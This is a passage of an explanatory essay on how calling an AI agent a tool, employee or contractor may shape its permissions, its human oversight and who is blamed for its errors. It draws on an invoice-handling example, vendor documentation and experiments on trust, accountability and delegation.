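# How calling an AI agent a tool, an employee or a contractor affects its access and oversight

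## What changes when an AI agent is called a tool, an employee or a contractor?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions, such as sending email or changing files, as well as producing text. The person who bought an agent may call it a "tool", while the chief executive calls it a "digital employee" in a speech and the security team calls it a "service account" (a login used by a program rather than a person). Each term comes from an older arrangement with its own habits for granting permissions, checking work and assigning blame. It is an open question how far people keep those habits when they apply the term to an AI agent.

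Definitions of an agent differ mainly in how much independence they require. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) includes any software system that contains at least one AI model and acts within an environment. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes more independent systems, which can make decisions and act "with limited human supervision". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, included only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, starting from a general instruction.

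"Tool" in that last sentence has a second meaning among AI engineers, who use it for software that an agent operates, such as a web browser or a connection to a file store. A manager who calls an agent a tool means the agent itself, and that is the sense relevant to how people control it.

In *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a survey commissioned by the identity-software vendor Okta, 92% of 292 executives reported widespread or moderate use of AI agents in their companies. The question gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples, so the figure probably includes some software that a stricter definition would exclude.

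### An agent that handles invoices

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, imagine a mid-sized firm with an AI agent in accounts payable, the part of the finance department that pays suppliers. The agent is named Heath Ledger and has a job title, a job description and monthly performance reviews. When an invoice arrives, the agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the due date. It matches the invoice to a purchase order and drafts a short memo on any discrepancy, such as a missing order number or a mismatched price. For routine cases it recommends that the firm approve, reject or hold the invoice. It can ask for missing documents or schedule an invoice for the next payment run on its own. It cannot release the money, which requires a human manager's signature.

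Commercial products work similarly. Microsoft sells a Payables Agent within Business Central, its business-management software. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent monitors a mailbox, reads PDF invoices, identifies the supplier, suggests how to classify each line in the accounts and drafts a purchase invoice. It stops and asks for help when it cannot identify a supplier, and it never posts an invoice without human approval.

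A category is the kind of thing people take an agent to be. The table sets out what four familiar categories suggest for the invoice agent. These expectations come from older practice, and firms may do something quite different.

| Category | Access | Oversight | Who answers for a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Runs under the login of the clerk who uses it | The clerk checks each result | The clerk |
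| Employee | Has its own account, with permissions to match a job description | A manager supervises and reviews performance | The manager, though colleagues may also blame the agent |
| Contractor | Has a narrow scope, such as one backlog of invoices, and an end date | A sponsor inside the firm accepts the work and decides on renewal | The sponsor, and perhaps the outside supplier |
| Service account | Has standing credentials that work until someone withdraws them | Often no named supervisor | Often unclear |

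The bottom row describes a familiar weakness in computer security. Dern (2025), in *AI Agents*, asks whether firms should manage agents like employees or like other programs, and says that, compared with staff, agents tend to lack a designated owner, a standard process for enforcing least privilege (the rule that an account should have only the permissions its task needs) and a formal way of removing access when the work ends. Dern was writing for Oasis Security, a security vendor, and offers a hypothetical case rather than data.

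Real systems combine features from several rows. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a service for managing agents' identities, requires every agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether it should keep its access. According to Microsoft, an agent may also have an owner, who handles credentials and configuration, and a manager, to whom it reports in the organisation's hierarchy. An invoice agent could therefore have a contractor's sponsor, an employee's manager and a program's technical owner. The manager can request more access for the agent's user account but cannot modify or delete the agent, which is less authority than most people would expect from the title.

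### Access, oversight and accountability

The columns of the table can vary independently. Access means the data an agent can reach and the actions it is allowed to take. Some researchers use the term "action space" for much the same thing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as the agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with.

Oversight is what people do to approve an agent's work beforehand, watch it as it happens and check it afterward. It largely determines an agent's autonomy, or how far the agent proceeds without a person stepping in. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) explicitly separates autonomy from access, with tools defining what an agent can do and autonomy depending on how someone has configured the system. Two firms could give the invoice agent the same permission to schedule payments but oversee it very differently. One might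 make a clerk confirm each scheduled payment, while the other has a clerk look over a list on Fridays. A firm could also give the agent access to its payroll files without changing the checks on payments.

Accountability concerns who is expected to answer for the agent's mistakes. This expectation may differ from legal liability, and people can be held more or less accountable than the other two columns would suggest. Wiles and colleagues describe an "accountability wedge", in which a manager comes to see an error as the AI employee's, although a firm cannot discipline software and the consequences still fall on people. Lee (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management and found a different mismatch, in which AI systems had taken over some decisions but the workers remained responsible for the outcomes. A clerk who approves hundreds of payments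 a day on an agent's recommendation might be in that position, with little real say over the payments but responsibility for each one they sign. The interviews show that the problem occurs, but 16 are too few to show how common it is.

Ordinary users seem to draw similar distinctions. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) made separate judgments about how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how much the AI should lead and who should have authority over important decisions. This suggests that a single label doesn't determine every control. Someone who is happy to call the invoice agent a colleague may still want to approve each payment.

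### Labels, beliefs and records

The label people give an agent, their beliefs about it and its record in the computer system are separate, and they often don't match.

The label is the word people use for an agent, and it may or may not change the category they put the agent in. A finance team can joke about "our new colleague Heath" and go on treating the software like a spreadsheet. Beliefs about how an agent behaves are part of a person's mental model, which Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe as an internal representation of a system that people build through use, prior knowledge and expectation. Their example of a harmful mistake involves no label. A programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a file that tells version-control software what to leave out, may end up sending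 sensitive data to an outside company. An accounts clerk could similarly assume that the invoice agent compares the bank details on each invoice with the supplier's record when it does not, leaving nobody to check for fraudulent bank details.

People can also put an AI agent in more than one category, which a survey that allows only one answer would miss. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) found that software developers saw AI agents both as powerful tools and as potential collaborators. Developers who thought they had far more expertise than the AI fell back on using it as a tool, or at best as a junior partner.

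How a system records an agent depends on technical needs that have little to do with whether people call it a tool or an employee. Microsoft's invoice agent has its own user identity, which looks like the employee row of the table. But Microsoft says the agent runs as a background task "in the context of" the user who activates it, which is closer to a tool. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* calls the person who reviews the agent's work an "agent supervisor".

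A single AI agent can appear in audit logs as both an application and a user. Microsoft explains that an agent in Entra Agent ID may have a second account for systems that accept only users. The audit log lists actions from the agent's main identity under a "service principal", the entry for an application, and actions from the second account under a user. Microsoft advises administrators to look up the account's identifier to find out what kind of entity it belongs to.

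Sometimes there is no separate record of what an agent did. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post on agent identity, warns that people commonly let agents use their personal logins, which allows the software to impersonate them and leaves gaps in accountability. Even if an agent has a job title and a place on the organisation chart, the log may then record its actions under the name of the clerk who started it.

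### Prediction and causation

An AI agent's category, such as tool or employee, predicts its controls if knowing the category helps an outsider guess them. The category causes the controls if changing only the category would change them. Statisticians write prediction as a difference between P(controls | employee) and P(controls | tool), the shares of agents in each category that have a given control. They write causation as a difference between P(controls | do(employee)) and P(controls | do(tool)), where "do" means that someone sets the category regardless of what would otherwise have determined it.

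A label can predict whether an agent needs human sign-off without affecting it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a firm runs 200 agents, 100 of which can move money. Staff call 80 of those 100 "employees" and the other 20 "tools", because agents with serious work tend to get names and titles. Of the 100 that cannot move money, staff call 20 "employees" and 80 "tools". The firm requires sign-off for 90% of the agents that can move money and 10% of the rest, regardless of what staff call them. As a result, 74 of the 100 "employees" need sign-off (72 that can move money and 2 that cannot), compared with only 26 of the 100 "tools". Renaming all 200 agents would not change any of these controls.

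The access an agent is given can also affect what people call it. A firm may give the invoice agent its own account and mailbox for technical reasons, after which people start to speak of it as a member of staff. Wiles and colleagues note that organisations choose both the systems they deploy and how they describe them, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the description. In their survey, 23% of managers said that their organisation lists AI agents on organisational or workflow charts, and the practice was most common in large firms and in technology and financial services. Such companies may well have stricter payment rules for reasons unrelated to what they call their software.

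Some definitions of these categories already include access or oversight, so using them to test whether the category affects either one would be circular. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a scheme that sorts workplace AI by its autonomy and by the amount of human involvement. When human involvement is low, for instance, an AI with little autonomy is a "tool" and one with a lot of autonomy is an "assistant". Human involvement is a form of oversight, so the category would predict oversight by definition. Wiles and colleagues' definition of an AI employee has nearly the same problem, because it requires a formal role, which can include data access or some authority to act. A fair test has to determine the category from people's words or beliefs and measure the controls separately.

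To test whether an agent's category predicts its access and oversight, a researcher would record each agent's label, what staff believe it is, its type of account, its permissions, its approval steps and the damage a mistake could do. If "employees" and "tools" that can move the same sums of money have the same controls, the task explains any broader difference between the two groups. If their controls differ, the category helps predict controls even after accounting for the task, although an unmeasured factor, such as a cautious head of security, could still explain the difference. An Okta survey hints that describing agents as workers may be only loosely linked to how they are controlled. Only 34% of the executives Okta surveyed said that their organisation always applies the same security controls to its "digital labor force" as to its human one. However, "always" is a demanding standard,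 and Okta sells products to close that gap.

Cases where a firm changes an agent's description but not its software would be better evidence of causation. Firms do reconsider how they treat agents, as when a technology company withdrew some of its digital employees' "rights" after a public backlash (Fortune, 2026). If someone had recorded agents' permissions and review times before and after a change of description, and compared them with those of agents whose description stayed the same, the order of events would help show whether the controls followed the label or the reverse.

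Random assignment is the clearest way to isolate the effect of a label, because it makes the label independent of how risky the task is. Wiles and colleagues gave managers identical documents with planted errors and varied the account of who had drafted them. Any difference beyond chance in how well the groups reviewed the documents must therefore come from the description. This design suits oversight and perceived accountability but does not test access, since the managers were not setting up an account. An equivalent experiment for access would give administrators the same specification of the invoice agent under different labels and compare the permissions they grant. In either experiment, researchers should also ask participants what they took the agent to be. Otherwise, a null result could mean either that categories do not matter or that the label did not change how anyone categorized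 the agent.

A label can only affect controls that somebody has the discretion to change. Microsoft's agent needs approval before it posts an invoice, whether the customer calls it a tool or an employee, or names it Heath. But the approver decides how carefully to read the draft, and the label could affect that decision.

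## Why might a name change how closely people watch a machine?

A manager who signs off an AI agent's work still has to decide how hard to look at it. A simplified rule, meant as an illustration and not a finding, is that a person checks a piece of work when

p × L × s > c

where p is the chance of an error as the person sees it, L is the loss an error would cause, s is the share of that loss the person expects to answer for, and c is the cost of checking. The rule assumes that checking always catches the error.

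Suppose the invoice agent drafts a payment. The manager thinks there is a 10% chance that something is wrong, a mistake would cost $2,000, and a proper check takes $110 worth of time. A manager who expects to answer for 60% of the loss has an expected loss of $120 (0.10 × $2,000 × 0.6), which is more than the cost of the check, so the manager checks. At 50%, the expected loss is $100, so the manager doesn't check. Checking is worthwhile for the manager only if their expected share is above 55%. The firm bears the whole loss, so it benefits from the check in both cases, spending $110 to prevent an expected loss of $200.

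Renaming the agent might change what the manager believes about errors (p), how much blame the manager expects (s), or how much the manager tries to find out before signing. It does not change the size of the payment, so L stays the same.

### Expectations about how a machine fails

People who start using an unfamiliar system have to guess how most of it works. Their mental models are usually incomplete, and they easily confuse similar systems. A label suggests a comparison that they can use to fill the gaps. A manager who thinks of the invoice agent as a tool, like a spreadsheet, may expect perfect arithmetic and blame any error on bad input. A manager who thinks of it as a junior employee may expect occasional mistakes, but also expect it to ask questions when something looks odd and not to repeat a mistake once corrected. An AI agent may not reliably meet any of these expectations.

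If labels work this way, they should affect which errors people miss, perhaps without changing how much they check overall. People have little reason to add up a total again if they expect the agent to be as exact as a spreadsheet, or to ask why a familiar supplier has a new bank account if they expect it to have a colleague's common sense.

It is harder to predict whether "employee" would lead to more checking than "tool". New employees usually get much more supervision than established ones. Tools vary too, since people rarely double-check a calculator but usually don't leave a power saw running unattended. A label may not change some checks, because people keep up needless routines that take little effort and save them from having to think. A clerk who has always ticked off each line of an invoice may keep doing so whatever the software is called.

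A label may also encourage people to respond to software socially. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of research from psychology and neighbouring fields, cites work by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass showing that people's reactions to computers can resemble their reactions to human collaborators. It also reports that computers using phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tend to appeal to dominant users, while those using "Perhaps you should do this" tend to appeal to submissive ones. Rewording a program's advice doesn't change what the program can do, and neither does renaming an agent. However, people who find a program appealing won't necessarily check its work less carefully.

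### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is a behaviour, and trust does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust an automated system but have no time to switch it on.

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. For the invoice agent, this would include the share of last month's drafts that were correct. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation, which would include whether the agent compares bank details with the supplier's record. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as the designers intended, which would include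 whether the agent's developer meant it to handle foreign invoices.

A new name adds no real information about any of these, but people may infer some from it, likely through the role it suggests. Lee and See note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, even when they know nothing about the particular engineer. People might likewise trust an agent called an "accounts payable specialist" as they would a human specialist, even though it lacks the training and references that justify that trust.

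Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and what it can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust". Parasuraman and Riley had named the corresponding behaviours "misuse" and "disuse" in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by false alarms. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

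A label that raises trust could improve or damage oversight, depending on how much people already trusted the agent. If a manager spends an hour checking every routine invoice from an agent that is nearly always right, a more reassuring name might reduce the checking to a level closer to what the agent's record justifies.

Labels may do little to help people tell an agent's strengths from its weaknesses. Lee and See distinguish trust in a whole system from trust in a particular function, and a label normally covers the whole system. A manager who decides that an agent named Heath is "good at the job" may have seen it read invoice amounts correctly a thousand times, but that is little evidence that it can spot fraud.

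First impressions matter more if experience is slow to correct them. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI system, with a fixed accuracy for each task, for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, prescribes. They also carried beliefs over between tasks, with a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicting a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of another. Their beliefs about accuracy strongly predicted whether they accepted the system's output.

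Slow updating could lead a manager to skip a check that is worth its cost. Suppose a manager expects errors in 5% of the agent's invoices, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from one error in 20 past invoices. The next ten invoices contain two errors. Bayes' rule would raise the estimate to 10%, or three errors in 30, but a manager who updates half as much would raise it only to 7.5%. Suppose also that a mistake costs $2,000, the manager expects to answer for 60% of that, and checking an invoice costs $110. With the 10% estimate, the manager's expected loss from an unchecked invoice is $120, so the check is worthwhile. With the 7.5% estimate, the expected loss is $90, so the manager lets the invoice through.

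The experiment by Biswas and colleagues supports the idea that beliefs persist. It did not test whether labels create those beliefs, because the researchers did not vary what they called the AI. As evidence that labels can create beliefs, they cite earlier experiments in which the metaphor used for an AI system affected what people expected of it.

Trusting people do not always pay less attention. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances. The scale measured a general tendency rather than trust in that particular system, but the result is a good reason to measure checking directly instead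 of inferring it from a questionnaire about trust.

### Expecting the blame

A manager may check an agent less if part of the blame for its mistakes will fall elsewhere, even if the manager thinks it is just as error-prone. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, break accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under what ground rules and with what consequences. A label might change several of these. "Tool" suggests that the user answers for the result, while "contractor" suggests that an outside supplier answers for some of it. "Employee" may suggest that some of the blame falls on the agent, as in the accountability wedge that Wiles and colleagues describe. Compared with "tool", the other two labels could lower s in the checking rule, even if the firm's written policy still makes the manager fully responsible.

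Small changes in wording can alter how people understand a demand for accountability. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) contrast "we ask that you explain", a polite request, with "you will be required to explain", an order. A word or two can also change whether people think they are answering to a sympathetic colleague or a hostile rival. They add that the effects of such signals on decisions still need more study.

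Even if a label makes people feel more accountable, they may not check any better. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the conditions under which accountability reduces people's biases, leaves them alone or makes them worse. Tetlock and Mellers list benefits, such as better-calibrated probability estimates and more serious attention to contrary evidence, and harms, such as defensiveness and a greater commitment to sunk costs. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The helpful kind applies before people decide, when they expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

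A manager who will have to explain a payment to an independent auditor is roughly in this position, but one who persuaded the board to hire a "digital employee" is not, and may defend its mistakes. The same label could therefore lead one office to check the agent's work well and another to make excuses for it.

What the manager has to answer for also matters. Under process accountability, people answer for how they reached a decision, and under outcome accountability, for how it turned out. Patil and colleagues report that laboratory experiments tend to favour process accountability. But participants in most of these experiments did not know which procedures their evaluators would approve of, which gave them a reason to think hard. In a firm with settled procedures, people may follow them even when they are defective. For example, a manager who must open every draft invoice could comply without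 reading any of them. An experiment on blame should therefore count the errors people find as well as the time they spend checking.

### Who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, overruling is likely to make matters worse, so a poorly informed superior does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

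The invoice agent can have some real authority over payments whatever people call it. Only the manager can release the money, but the agent has already matched the purchase order, chosen which discrepancies to mention and recommended a decision. A label would give the agent more authority only if it led the manager to investigate less, for instance by making the recommendation seem like a specialist's finished advice instead of raw output that somebody still has to work through.

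In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior's preferred project is worth B. The subordinate finds out which projects are good with probability e, and then recommends the one that suits the subordinate best. On average this is worth αB to the superior, where α measures how closely their interests agree. A superior who investigates successfully gets B, while one who learns nothing approves the recommendation, if there is one, and gets eαB on average. The gain from becoming informed is the difference:

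(1 − αe) × B

The superior keeps investigating until the cost of a little more effort outweighs this gain. Suppose B is $2,000 and e is 0.9. The gain from becoming informed is then $560 if α is 0.8, but only $290 if α is 0.95. A manager who starts to see the agent as a colleague with the firm's interests at heart might raise α like this, and would then have about half as much reason to investigate, even though the agent works exactly as before.

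Heavy workloads and tight deadlines also shift real authority to subordinates. A manager who oversees many people has less time to learn about each one's work, and an urgent decision leaves little time to investigate. If a label mainly makes people defer to whoever prepared the work, its effect should be largest when the manager is busy or knows little about the supplier.

Sharing responsibility among several superiors can also weaken supervision, because each gets only part of the benefit of monitoring and can leave it to the others. Aghion and Tirole note that extra monitors can still improve supervision if the cost of monitoring rises steeply enough for each one. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID allows an agent to have a sponsor, an owner and a manager. If each expected to answer for a third of a $2,000 loss, a 10% chance of error would cost each of them about $67 on average, so none would spend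 $110 on a check.

One part of the theory applies poorly to software. In the model, a superior who interferes less gives the subordinate more reason to show initiative, which partly makes up for the loss of control. A human clerk may well prepare better proposals for a boss who rarely overrules them, but there is no obvious reason to expect this of an invoice agent. A firm whose managers approve the agent's drafts without checking them may lose control and gain only the time saved.

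### When a small difference changes behaviour

The checking rule assumes that a check is either done in full or not at all, and that it always works. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, drop both assumptions. In their model, a worker decides whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system, and if they delegate, how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and a worker who finds an error redoes the task. Workers weigh the effort against their own stake in the outcome, which is usually smaller than that of the institution they work for.

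For a worker who delegates, the net gain from checking is

(chance of AI error) × (chance of catching it) × (worker's stake × chance that redoing succeeds − cost of redoing) − cost of checking

The worker's stake corresponds to L × s. If checking always catches the error, and redoing the task is free and always succeeds, this reduces to the simpler rule.

Workers in the model do the task by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it with checks. For any given level of checking, each extra bit of delegation changes the worker's payoff by the same amount, so the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing. A tiny difference in the ability to verify can therefore sharply change workers' behaviour.

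With the paper's default numbers, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. If doing a task by hand reduces the worker's payoff by 1 unit, the formulas imply that the decision to delegate depends on the worker's "verification reliability", a measure of skill at catching AI errors. At a reliability of 0.34, the worker does every task by hand. At 0.36, the worker delegates every task and checks the AI's work with an effort of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. The checks catch only about 35% of the AI's errors, and the overall success rate falls to about 74%. The worker benefits by saving effort, but the value to the institution drops from 7.2 units to about 7.05.

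The jump in this example is between working by hand and delegating with checks. Among people who delegate anyway, checking starts from zero and increases gradually as their ability to verify improves. A manager whose firm has already handed its invoices to an agent cannot easily go back to preparing them by hand, so a label that slightly changes the manager's beliefs should have only a small effect on how much they check. Sudden changes are more likely where people can still choose to do the job themselves, or where any worthwhile check takes a large minimum effort.

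In Huang and colleagues' basic model, workers have accurate beliefs and no biases, yet some still delegate more than is good for the institution. Light checking therefore does not by itself show that a label has misled anyone. But a label could make the problem worse if it led workers to overestimate the AI's accuracy, because workers who do so in the model delegate too much in a wider range of cases. Rewarding workers for checking, where the institution can observe it, narrows that range and expands delegation with checks.

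These results are mathematical. Huang and colleagues also fit the model to data from a clinician who diagnosed 38 patient cases with and without AI help, but they did so to show how to estimate the model's quantities, not to test its causal claims. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI, and matched the experts on every condition in 15 cases, compared with 17 when working alone.

### Telling the explanations apart

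In the invoice example, a check costs $110. A manager who sees a 10% chance of error and expects to answer for 60% of the loss has $120 at stake, so the manager checks. If a label lowers the perceived chance of error to 9%, the stake falls to $108. If it instead lowers the expected share of the loss to 50%, the stake falls to $100. The manager skips the check in both cases, so seeing the manager skip it would not show whether the label had raised trust or shifted blame.

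Asking managers how confident they are in the agent's work would help show whether the label "employee" works by raising trust or by shifting blame. Managers who see the label should rate the work as more likely to be correct if it raises trust, but their confidence need not change if it shifts blame. Confidence measured after the review could rise even if blame was the cause, because someone who reads a document carelessly finds fewer errors and may conclude that it was good. Asking before the review avoids this problem but may put people on their guard, so it would be safer to ask a separate group who see the same label.

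A stronger test would change one other condition along with the label and see whether the label's effect shrinks.

| What the label changes | What an experiment should find | What should shrink the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations about failure | People miss different kinds of error under different labels | A list of the errors the agent tends to make |
| Trust | More confidence in the work before reading it | The agent's actual error rate |
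| Expected blame | A smaller expected share of responsibility, with no necessary change in confidence | A clear statement, before the review, of who answers for mistakes |
| Real authority | Fewer overruled recommendations, especially when managers are busy or poorly informed | More time, and the original documents |

Aghion and Tirole suggest that one measure of real authority is how often superiors overrule their subordinates, corrected for proposals that subordinates hold back because they expect a refusal. With an AI agent, this measure is also hard to interpret because managers should rarely overrule an agent that is usually right. Planting errors in the work, as Wiles and colleagues did in their experiment with managers, gives every participant something to overrule.

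The conditions in the table may not fully separate the explanations. An error rate broken down by type would correct both people's trust and their expectations about failure. If managers are told that they will answer for every mistake, they might also infer that the agent makes a lot of them, which would raise both p and s.

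## What happened when earlier machines were given different names?

Long before AI agents became common in offices, researchers tested how people responded to different descriptions of the same machine. They used chatbots, written accounts of automated decisions and partly self-driving cars. In most experiments, they asked people what they thought of a system or what they would do with it. Far fewer experiments measured how closely people watched it.

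### A travel assistant modelled on a toddler

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, told people that a travel chatbot was "modeled after" one of four characters. They chose characters that differed in warmth (how good-natured and sincere someone seems) and competence (how capable they seem), two traits that dominate people's judgments of one another. The four were a "trained professional travel assistant" (warm and competent), a "shrewd travel executive" (competent but cold), a "toddler" (warm but not competent) and an "inexperienced teenager" (neither). A control group got no description.

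Five customer-support workers typed the chatbot's replies, using a fixed database of flights and hotels, and did not know which description of it each participant had seen. Participants compared holidays in New York, Berlin and Paris and chose two flights and a hotel. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected they were talking to a human, which left 140.

The table compares the low-competence descriptions (toddler and teenager) with the high-competence ones (professional and executive). The last column shows each gap divided by the typical spread of the answers. The final two rows come from a separate experiment in which 80 people read a description but never used the chatbot.

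| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Low competence | High competence | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 | +0.8 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 | −0.5 |
| Intention to adopt, after use | 4.25 | 3.42 | −0.7 |
| Desire to cooperate, after use | 4.39 | 3.69 | −0.9 |
| Interest in trying it, never used | 1.50 | 2.95 | +1.4 |
| Desire to cooperate, never used | 1.58 | 2.80 | +1.2 |

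An impressive description made people keener to try the chatbot but less keen to keep it. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. A chatbot described as a toddler, for example, would exceed expectations by booking flights. In a further experiment with five descriptions and about 20 people for each, intention to adopt the chatbot fell as the described competence rose, but only the toddler description differed significantly from any of the others.

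People who read no description of the chatbot expected nearly as much from it (2.99) as people who read a high-competence description (3.10). The high-competence descriptions therefore added little to what people already assumed, and most of the effect came from the low-competence ones.

People who read a warm description of the chatbot were more willing to cooperate with it afterward (4.23, compared with 3.85), but no more likely to say that they would adopt it. They also wrote more per conversation (101 words instead of 82) and spent about four minutes longer on it. But the kinds of words in the conversations did not differ significantly between any of the descriptions. Apparently, people can change their opinion of a system a good deal and still use it in much the same way.

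The experiment is weak evidence about oversight because participants had no errors to catch and lost nothing if the booking was poor. Khadpe and colleagues also kept the chatbot's performance at a human level throughout. They suggest that people are less forgiving of mistakes by a system they expected to be competent. If so, a manager might watch an "expert" agent more closely after its first bad invoice. Testing that would require a system that sometimes fails, and they list varying the chatbot's competence as future work.

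### Other words and other motives

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) compared ten terms that researchers had used for systems that make or support decisions, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer program", "decision support system", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model".

The first of their two experiments gave 397 participants only a term for the system. They rated properties such as its complexity, its capability and how far humans could control it, and judged whether it or a human would do better at various tasks. The second, with 622 people, reused an earlier study's short stories, in which an algorithm assigned work, set schedules, hired staff or evaluated them. Participants in that study had trusted the algorithm less than a human manager for hiring and evaluation, but about equally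 for the more mechanical tasks. Langer and colleagues replaced "algorithm" with other terms to see whether the word affected judgments of trust and fairness.

The choice of term affected what properties people saw in a system, such as its complexity, and how they evaluated it, such as how much they trusted it. This overall effect could come from a few of the 45 possible pairs of the ten terms, so a particular change of wording may not matter. The ten terms did not include "employee" or "contractor".

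Langer and colleagues point out that people rely on the label when they know little else, and their participants knew very little. A manager who has seen an invoice agent's work every day for a year knows much more. The terms therefore probably influenced participants in these experiments more than they would influence an experienced user, though the effect could be similar for someone deciding whether to buy an agent they have never tried.

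A description can also concern a system's motives. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023), people talked to the same conversational AI after reading that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Those who perceived a caring motive rated the AI as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. In Lee and See's terms, this is a belief about purpose affecting a judgment of performance. But the study compared participants by the motive they perceived, which could differ from the one they had read about. People inclined to trust AI may have been readier to see it as caring, so the finding does not measure the effect of the statement alone.

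In an interview with MIT News, one of the researchers said that describing an AI agent to users changes their behaviour as well as their mental model, and that the AI then changes too because it responds to them. Renaming an agent may therefore affect its work. A manager who thinks of the invoice agent as a junior colleague might explain an unusual supplier to it in full, while someone who thinks of it as a tool might type only a few words. If the fuller instructions led to better drafts, the label would have lowered the agent's actual error rate as well as the manager's estimate of it, and less checking might be justified.

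### Who gets the blame

In 2018, Christie's sold a portrait made with a machine-learning algorithm for $432,500. Its publicity said an artificial intelligence had created the work, although a Paris art collective had selected, printed and marketed it, apparently using code that another artist had posted online. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, used a similar story to test whether such language affects who people hold responsible.

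One group read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, and the other read about an AI artist that acted for itself. Participants then rated how responsible the AI and the people involved were, and divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people. The test statistics imply about 320 participants.

By those statistics, describing the AI as an agent increased the responsibility participants gave to the AI itself by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. It lowered the artist's responsibility and raised that of the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, each by a little under 0.4. The artist's share of the money fell by about 0.6 standard deviations, and the technologist's rose by about 0.5. Participants still held the artist the most accountable of the people involved, whichever description they had read.

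In an office, the manager who uses the invoice agent is most like the artist, and the vendor that built it is most like the technologist. If the result carries over, calling the agent an employee would shift some blame from the manager to the vendor and the software. A manager who expected this would have less reason to check the agent's work.

Mistakes may strengthen the link between seeing an AI as humanlike and blaming it. In a separate study by Epstein and colleagues, which did not vary how the AI was described, people who saw the AI as more humanlike gave it more responsibility. The correlation was 0.50 when the artwork had broken copyright law and led to a fine, and 0.21 when it had sold at a prestigious auction.

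The tool and agent stories differed in more than the name they gave the software. The tool story described software that a person operated, while the agent story described software that acted independently, in language that made it sound human. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which of these differences mattered. A firm that only changes the name on an organisation chart is making a smaller change and should probably expect a smaller effect.

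*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, published in 2025, found that describing AIs as agents leads people to consider the companies that create them less responsible for their mistakes. In the earlier art experiment, the technologist's responsibility went up. The results may differ because Epstein and colleagues asked about an individual inventor alongside an artist who could lose responsibility, while the later study asked about a company. It is therefore unsafe to assume that blame taken off the user shifts to the vendor.

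Some of these effects may persist as people get used to AI. In the 2025 study, describing an AI as an agent made people with less AI experience see it as more humanlike, but it reduced the company's perceived responsibility among experienced people too. A finance team that finds the name "Heath" silly might still divide the blame differently because of how people talk about the software.

### Names for driver assistance

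Cars offer the closest older parallel to an AI agent that needs supervision. A system that engineers classify as Level 2 controls speed and lane position, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Manufacturers sold these systems under names that implied very different amounts of supervision.

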